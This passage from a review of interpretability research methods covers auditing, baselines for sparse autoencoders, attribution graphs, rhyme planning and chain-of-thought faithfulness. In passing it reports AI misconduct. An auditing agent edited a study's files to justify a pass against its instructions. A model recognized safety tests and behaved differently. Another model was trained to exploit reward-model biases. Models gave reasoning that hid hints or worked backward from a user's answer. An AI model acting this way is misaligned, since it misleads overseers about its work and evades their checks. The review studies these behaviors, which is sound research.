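*Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, reports its circuits in a similar way. It found a circuit with each of five seeds and kept only components that appeared in at least four. In the model ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit met this threshold, compared with 3,394 of 9,461 neurons. Reporting these counts lets readers see that heads were much more consistent across seeds than neurons.

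### Continuous public auditing

Many failed replications and small corrections never become papers and remain in chat servers, forum threads and private messages, where newcomers are unlikely to find them. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform that would collect these results alongside the studies they concern. Researchers could post reruns, negative results, partial results and criticism at any time, including after peer review. They could also propose guidelines and debate them with links to experiments.

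The platform would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turned out to be false, it would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. Software agents could rerun code and trace long chains of claims, with people checking their work. Lan and colleagues point to genetics, where researchers agreed in 2001 on the minimum information that a report of a microarray experiment must contain.

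The main practical obstacle is that checking other people's work takes time and brings little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and replications would help, as public code helps programmers find jobs. They haven't yet recruited users, so nobody knows whether enough researchers would take part.

A more basic objection to checklists is that they can give false assurance, as Lan and colleagues themselves warn. A study could have code that runs, a null model and five seeds, and still test the wrong claim. Lan and colleagues therefore want guidelines to be only one consideration in judging a study. Bai and colleagues likewise say that passing their audit doesn't guarantee quality, although a failure identifies something to fix. They also found that yes-or-no items work badly when the evidence is mixed. In early runs, their auditing agent sometimes edited a study's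 files to justify a pass, against its instructions, so they restricted its access and tracked every change.

Publishing the measurements behind each tick would reduce this risk. A circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.81 and one with 0.97 both pass a threshold of 0.8, but a reader who can see the numbers will trust the second more.

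## Comparing with simpler methods and earlier findings

A latent can reappear with every seed and pass every causal test, yet give researchers no information they couldn't have got by asking the model in plain English. A claim that a method is useful or gives new insight therefore needs a comparison with the best simple method for the same job, which is a harder baseline than a random or untrained control.

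| Claim about a method | Simple alternative to try |
|---|---|
| It steers the model toward a concept | Ask for the concept in the prompt, or fine-tune on examples |
| It detects a concept in text | Train a linear probe, count words, or ask a language model to read the text |
| Its descriptions reveal what the model is processing | Write descriptions from the input text alone |
| It exposes flaws in a dataset | Read the examples that an ordinary classifier ranks highest |

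### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simple methods at steering (making a model bring a concept into its answers) and detection (recognizing the concept in text). The study covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from public descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, language models wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples used a related word in a different sense, to make it harder to detect the concept just by spotting words.

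For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

and is 0 if any part is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing, so a method can't win by repeating the concept until the text falls apart. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and scored the method on five others.

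| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations.

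Methods that use activations did slightly better than prompting at detection. However, a classifier that only counted words came within 0.03 of the best score, so most of these detection scores can be explained without reference to the model's internals. Wu and colleagues note that text written by language models has statistical quirks that word counts can exploit, so the classifier might fall further behind on natural text.

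Prompting steered better on average than every other method, and its lead was bigger in the larger Gemma model. It scored about 0.7 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, while SAEs scored below 0.2 in both. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so doing well at one task is poor evidence that a method will do well at the other.

AxBench tests each latent together with its public description, so a latent with a wrong description scores badly even if it steers well toward something else. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the SAEs' result. Their figures show what a user could expect from the SAEs and labels available at the time, not the best that SAEs can do.

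### Replies that choose better latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents because they selected latents by what activates them rather than by how they affect the output. To find latents that affect the output, Arad et al. amplified each one while the model processed the prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model became to produce the words that the latent's direction favors. Few latents scored well on both this test and a test of what activates them.

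Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B using only latents with high output scores. The average steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported. But their rerun without any filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so about three quarters of the gain at layer 31 came from something other than the filter. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable language-model judge could explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's.

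The filter also limits the SAE's average to concepts whose latents passed, while the averages for LoRA (0.602 and 0.580) and prompting (1.075 and 1.072) cover all 500. The SAE can't help a user who wants one of the discarded concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts and report how many were dropped.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions instead. They matched latents of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. With these labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, but still scored below prompting. This is good evidence that bad labels had lowered SAEs' steering scores. It doesn't establish that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting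 also scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the labels were simpler. They also state that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but the AxBench paper describes choosing it separately for each concept.

There is still no settled way to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the strongest statistical association with a behavior is also suboptimal.

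### SAE probes under difficult conditions

Comparing steering with prompting may be unfair, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. SAEs have a better chance of competing with simpler methods at detection, because if each latent stands for one concept, a classifier that uses only a few latents should need little training data and not rely on irrelevant patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with five other methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The other methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used the model's activations directly.

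They asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. With $B$ for the set of ordinary methods and $S$ for the SAE probes, the benefit of having SAEs is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of } B \cup S) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of } B)$$

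The benefit can be negative because an SAE probe may look best on the validation data by luck, a problem called the winner's curse. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no meaningful average improvement when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

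An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted Anthropic's approach on 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the rival probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a rival probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent wins had come from having access to more of the text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

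In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks that the training data didn't contain. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts, although the researchers had expected SAE probes to handle the change better. Probes on about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, and probes on single latents couldn't fit even the training data.

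Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. On familiar test prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations. On the new prompts, it scored 0.048 lower, and retraining the SAEs on chat data reduced this gap only to 0.039. The team scaled back its SAE research after these and other negative results, though it didn't conclude that SAEs were useless.

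### What a linear probe's win shows

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the DeepMind results don't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalize better, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Smith and colleagues agree that this is possible. Marks thinks it would be fairer to let people read the latents' descriptions and exclude the irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks, using a language model to judge relevance. Two of the probes improved, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than they had lost on the new data.

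Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the linear probe learns the concept people used to label the data, while the model may use a slightly different one. If so, a probe could match the labels better than an SAE latent but capture the model's concept less accurately. Researchers could check this by comparing how well the two predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the human labels.

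Marks also argues that a linear probe shouldn't count as an interpretability method when researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. On this view, the DeepMind result counts against interpretability in general for this task, not just against SAEs. The result is useful to anyone who needs to catch harmful requests, because the probe works and takes little compute.

### Where internal methods have helped

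SAEs have done better at suggesting what to look for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one latent separated their harmful and harmless prompts because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed. They might have found these flaws in the data without an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by reading the text that most activated an ordinary probe.

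Internal methods can also help when nobody has the right labeled data. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a case with few labeled examples, where ablating SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). In an example from Marks and colleagues, a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies but relies on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

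Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team published in late 2025, describes a clearer success from safety testing. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on existing tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, so the result supports working with activations but not using SAEs to do it. The 8% figure is reliable only if the steering removed the recognition without itself causing misbehavior, which the DeepMind team calls a core difficulty of such experiments.

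### Descriptions written without the activations

Some newer methods give a model's activations to a second language model, which describes them in words. If the first model has read "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the description mentions Paris, that doesn't by itself show that the method revealed what the first model was computing, because anyone could have guessed Paris from the prompt.

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues tested whether such descriptions contain more than can be inferred from the input text. In their control, the describing model answers the same questions using only the input text, without the activations. If the real method does better than this control, the activations may account for the difference. On datasets from earlier work, methods could succeed without any access to the model's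 internals. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing model rather than in the model under study.

A tie with this control means that the benchmark can't detect whether the activations contain anything more, because the input text is enough to answer the questions. A better benchmark would use questions about something that only the model under study has learned, such as a fact from private fine-tuning that isn't in the prompt. The describing model could then answer correctly only by using the activations or by guessing. Its accuracy when given activations from a different prompt would show how often it guesses right.

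### Checking whether a finding is new

Crediting improvements to the wrong cause is an old problem in machine learning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticized four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress instead of clarify, and misusing language. As an example of the second, it cited work showing that carefully tuned versions of an old type of language model could match or beat newer designs. The gains credited to new architectures had come largely from better tuning. Comparing an SAE with an untuned probe has the same weakness, because the SAE's advantage may come from the difference in tuning.

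Their fourth complaint matters for judging novelty, because a new name can hide an old result. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to decades of research on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and compare today's circuits with 1990s work that extracted simple machines from recurrent networks. A literature search should therefore use terms from several fields, including statistics and neuroscience. It should also cover informal sources. A commenter on the DeepMind results recalled finding in 2023 that probe directions classify well but steer badly, while differences in means do both well. That finding appeared only as one figure in a longer paper. AxBench found much the same contrast two years later, on a far larger scale.

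It also helps to check whether a finding made with a new method is itself new. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the labels, and the vote contradicted 25% of them. The latent led the researchers to this problem, but logistic regression flagged similar sentences, and the dataset's creators had already reported that native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. The new result is a higher estimate of the error rate, which depends on the three models' judgments being reliable. The single latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences whose labels the vote overturned, although the two did about equally well overall.

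A new fact should let readers predict something they couldn't before. One SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in their French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues guessed that it responded to the English words rather than the idea. They tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent was most active in English and inactive in French. Readers can now expect a filter built on this latent to fail on French text, which they couldn't have predicted from the English score alone.

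### Judging interpretability by tasks

The negative results on SAEs helped persuade Nanda's team that the field had been measuring the wrong things. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the balance between sparsity and reconstruction, without knowing how a given reconstruction error would affect any practical use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) calls for objective tasks that connect to concrete safety goals and give results on today's models.

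The team calls these proxy tasks. Success on a good one should change a researcher's mind about progress toward the real goal. Researchers should try prompting, probing and other simple methods first, and develop more complex ones only if these fail. The team allows for curiosity-driven research, but recommends limiting its time, ideally to about two weeks, and then using a task to check the result.

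Critics doubt that task scores can substitute for understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have overhead that competing methods lack, so work survives by scoring well, whether or not it explains anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that demanding quick, visible benefits steers people away from deep science. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps.

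Like Joshi and colleagues, Nanda's team recognizes that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real one. Its example is a lie detector that could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception because it catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The team recommends continuing to test the method on different data and replacing the task if it stops tracking the goal. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state beforehand which conditions a result depends on, so that others know which changes should make it fail.

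Nanda's team judges a method by whether it beats well-tuned simple methods on a task that matters, and gives no credit for a more complete map of a network until the map also helps do this. Joshi and colleagues would instead want a defined causal quantity, evidence that identifies it, and reasons to expect the result to hold elsewhere.

They could agree on a prediction test, because Nanda's team counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. Suppose researchers claim to understand how a lie detector works. They write down which lies it will miss in a new set of conversations before anyone runs it on them. A second group makes its own predictions from the conversations and the detector's past scores, without seeing the explanation. If the first group does clearly better, the explanation has added information that the simpler evidence did not provide.

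## Judging claims about a model's reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it may have learned a direct link between the two cities from text that mentions both. The answer alone can't show which. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model and concluded in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that it does both at once.

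Words such as "works out", "plans" and "believes" usually describe people, and they imply more than "encodes" or "affects". A reader who accepts that Haiku works out the state will expect it to do the same for other cities, and to name the wrong capital when it gets the state wrong.

### What it takes to represent something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Jacqueline Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for saying that an activation represents something. Each condition suggests an experiment on the Dallas prompt.

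| Condition | What it means here | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activation differs between cities in Texas and cities elsewhere | Train a probe to predict the state, and test it on cities left out of training |
| Use | The model relies on that information to name the capital | Remove the information and see whether the model stops answering "Austin" |
| Possible misrepresentation | The activation can indicate the wrong state, and the answer then goes wrong in the matching way | Make it indicate California and see whether the model answers "Sacramento" |

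An activation that the model needs for every factual question could pass a crude version of the second test without representing a state, because damaging it would make "Austin" disappear too. That general role makes it much harder to explain why changing the activation would produce "Sacramento". Ordinary mistakes offer similar evidence. For example, a model might answer "Santa Fe" when asked for the capital of the state containing El Paso, which is in Texas. If the activation indicates New Mexico on that prompt, the model has probably placed El Paso in New Mexico and then correctly named that state's capital.

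### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

To find candidate steps, Lindsey and colleagues used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Its learned units, called features, play the part that latents play in an SAE. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

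$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, $W^{k \to \ell}$ is a learned matrix, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time, on tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

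To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP output as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the copy works the same way, because the error nodes correct whatever the copy's MLP outputs get wrong.

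With attention and normalization fixed, features affect one another linearly. An attribution graph draws these effects as edges, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Adding up the edges into a feature gives its total input. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behavior explained.

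An attribution graph is built from a replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses by ablating features and measuring how other features responded. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. When they made the same changes to both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers.

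Some graphs leave out the part of the computation that matters. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace stops when it reaches one. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. The graphs also can't show why the model attended where it did. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(b)" but didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

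Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, which they call existence proofs, so these cases don't show how often Haiku uses the mechanisms they describe.

### From Dallas to Austin

The graph for the Dallas prompt had groups of features for Texas, for capitals and for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labeled the features by hand before measuring any intervention's effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. They then inhibited one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations.

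Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Both results fit a process with separate parts for identifying the state and for choosing what to say about it.

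In the most informative experiment, the researchers found features for California using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. After this swap, the model answered "Sacramento", which meets Harding's third condition for that prompt. Some swaps to places other than US states required a stronger intervention, possibly because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

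The interventions have two weaknesses. The inhibition pushed features below zero, which never happens in normal operation, so it may have put the model in an unusual state. The method also guarantees that effects on features before a chosen layer agree with the graph. It doesn't guarantee changes in the model's answers, so Lindsey and colleagues treat those as the most important evidence.

The graph also had direct positive connections from Dallas to Austin, so the researchers say that two-step reasoning coexists with a shortcut. The experiments don't establish how much each contributes. The claim that Haiku uses a representation of the state when it answers this question is well supported, but saying that it answers by working out the state leaves out the shortcut.

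Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since applied attribution graphs to small open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. In their joint notes, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that this work reproduced many of the original findings, though error nodes often blocked the trace. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) mentions that circuits for multi-step questions in Gemma-2-2B look similar to Claude's. The joint notes also compare an attribution graph to an execution trace. The graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts about states in general.

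### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

The researchers suppressed these features, injected one for "green", and repeated the intervention at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected words earlier in the line by making comparisons such as "like a" more likely. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

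Hanna and Ameisen base their definition of planning on this case. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. They require both because predicting a future token from activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its later tokens can be predicted many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need to plan them.

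Haiku's "rabbit" features meet both conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such features in the others, or Haiku may not always plan. "Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes" fits this evidence better than "Haiku plans its rhymes".

### Looking for plans in other models

Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so outside researchers have had to look for planning in other models. Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after that is "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the models fail to choose "an" more often, and multiplying them by five corrected many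 failures. Multiplying random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" largely through other features. These results are good evidence of planning one word ahead.

The evidence for planning whole lines of poetry was weaker. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the two largest models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which showed that they chose the rhyme in advance. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models chose those words with the rhyme in mind.

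Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, conclude that implicit planning is universal in the 23 open models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the difference between average activations on lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme of the second line. They then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the rhyme they had steered toward about as often as it chose the original rhyme when given lines written without steering.

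That conclusion depends on the steering position. Every model responded at the last word of the first line, but only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the newline. Steering at the last word may only change the sound the model later retrieves to rhyme with, so a model that improvises could respond too. The test with the missing word is better evidence of backward planning. Its disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen's result may come from their design. They kept steering toward the new rhyme while comparing the two contexts, which could have hidden a small benefit from the better context.

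Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can decode information from a position the model hardly uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the newline. They then replaced that activation with the newline activation from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the resulting lines took the other poem's rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect, though patching the last word of the first line worked well. These two models encode the rhyme at the newline but rely on the earlier word when they write.

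*Planning or Improvisation?* tested the newline in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change that line's rhyme. The paper also patched the newline's entire state between poems that differed only in the rhyme word of the previous line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. This second test doesn't need a transcoder, so a poor choice of features can't explain the failure.

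The paper describes its result as a boundary condition, not a refutation, since Haiku is far larger than these models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline either. Causal evidence supports planning at the newline in Haiku and a few Gemma models, but it hasn't been established as a general property of language models.

### Beliefs and hidden goals

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four further requirements for calling a representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. For example, a researcher could apply them to a direction that separates true statements from false ones, after converting each statement's position along that direction into a probability.

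To test accuracy, the researcher checks the direction on facts that the model could have learned. Popular misconceptions make good test cases, because a direction that tracks how familiar a sentence sounds will get them wrong. Coherence requires the probabilities to fit together, so that

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) \approx 1$$

If a probe gives "Dallas is in Texas" a 0.9 probability of being true, it should give "Dallas is not in Texas" about 0.1. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can be accurate on them and still fail this test. Uniformity means that a direction found with statements about geography also works for statements about medicine or history. To test whether the model uses the direction, a researcher moves the activation for "Dallas is in Texas" toward "false" and checks whether the model's later answers change accordingly. For example, the model might stop naming Austin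 as the capital of the state Dallas is in.

Claims about a model's goals also need care. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. They describe the model as always "thinking" about the biases when it acts as an assistant.

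If a feature is active in every conversation, its activity doesn't show whether the biases matter in a particular one. Experiments provide better evidence that the model uses the bias features. One supposed bias favored poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself, and inhibiting the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. In another case, the bias features affected the model's recommendation of chocolate for soup, but other pathways were the main cause. The experiments support the claim that these features contribute to several behaviors that exploit the biases, which is more precise than a claim about what the model is thinking about.

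### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this text reports what determined the answer by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the text mentions it. In one such test, Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose "(A)" when it was wrong, and justified the choice in their explanations without mentioning the pattern. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points.

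Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a supposed answer, and picked out the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They then measured

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the text says the hint was used}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

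The average disclosure rate for planted hints was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Some answers would switch on a second run even without a hint, so the measure needs a correction for chance. A model could also disclose every planted hint and still leave out other influences on its answer.

Other experiments change the reasoning text instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same when most of the text is missing, the model didn't need that text. Lanham and colleagues found that models' reliance on the text varied widely between tasks and that larger models relied on it less on most of the tasks tested.

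These experiments test something different from the hint tests, because text can influence an answer without reporting what caused it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku can't work out that cosine directly, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to the attribution graph, it had worked backward from the user's answer. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved its answer for the cosine away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps led to the new one.

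Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 in Haiku's text would probably change the final answer, so the text would pass a test of influence, but it would fail a test of disclosure because it presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation. In a comparison case where Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. Lindsey and colleagues caution that the examples are somewhat artificial and that they already had a clear guess about what they would find. Their graphs also don't explain why Haiku attended to the suggestion.

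Written reasoning also can't show where a model's abilities came from. To study what reasoning training adds, Venhoff and colleagues applied steering vectors to the base models from which reasoning models were trained. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose which type of reasoning step to steer the base model toward. On average, this closed about 76% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. That may be right, but they trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's own tokens, so the vectors may have supplied part of the ability.

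### Reports about internal states

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed one pathway estimating the sum's approximate size and another computing its last digit, 5. The model apparently learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

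The graph may not be the definitive account of the algorithm either. According to the joint replication notes, transcoders can break up geometric structure. The notes also cite evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Neither the graph nor the helix account includes carrying the 1.

A model's statement that it knows something may similarly reflect only that a name is familiar. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default unless features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues made the model act as if it knew something it didn't by changing these features. They also traced one false answer to this mechanism. Haiku recognized a researcher's name, apparently treated this as a sign that it could name one of the person's papers, and answered incorrectly.

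To test a model's self-reports, researchers need to know what the correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) did this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, while asking a Claude model whether it noticed an injected thought. The injection makes the model more likely to talk about bread anyway, so a trial counted as a success only if the model first said it noticed something and then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to notice an injection in 100 trials without one, though this result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3%. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections did not make the model say yes to them.

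*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) obtained the same 20% with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. But performance fell sharply on closely related tasks, such as picking the injected concept from a list. The model was much better at judging how strong the injection was, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. It may have detected a disturbance without being able to identify it.

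These experiments support the claim that the model sometimes detects an injected concept under the conditions tested. They don't show that the model's reports about its ordinary states are accurate, because injections create activations that may never occur in normal use. For ordinary states, researchers can check whether a second model that sees only the conversation predicts the reports equally well.

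### One claim, from decoding to prediction

A claim about a model's reasoning, such as that it "works out the state before naming the capital", should be no stronger than the evidence for it.

| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts the state for cities it wasn't trained on, and does better than a probe on the token embeddings | "The state is decodable before the model names the capital" |
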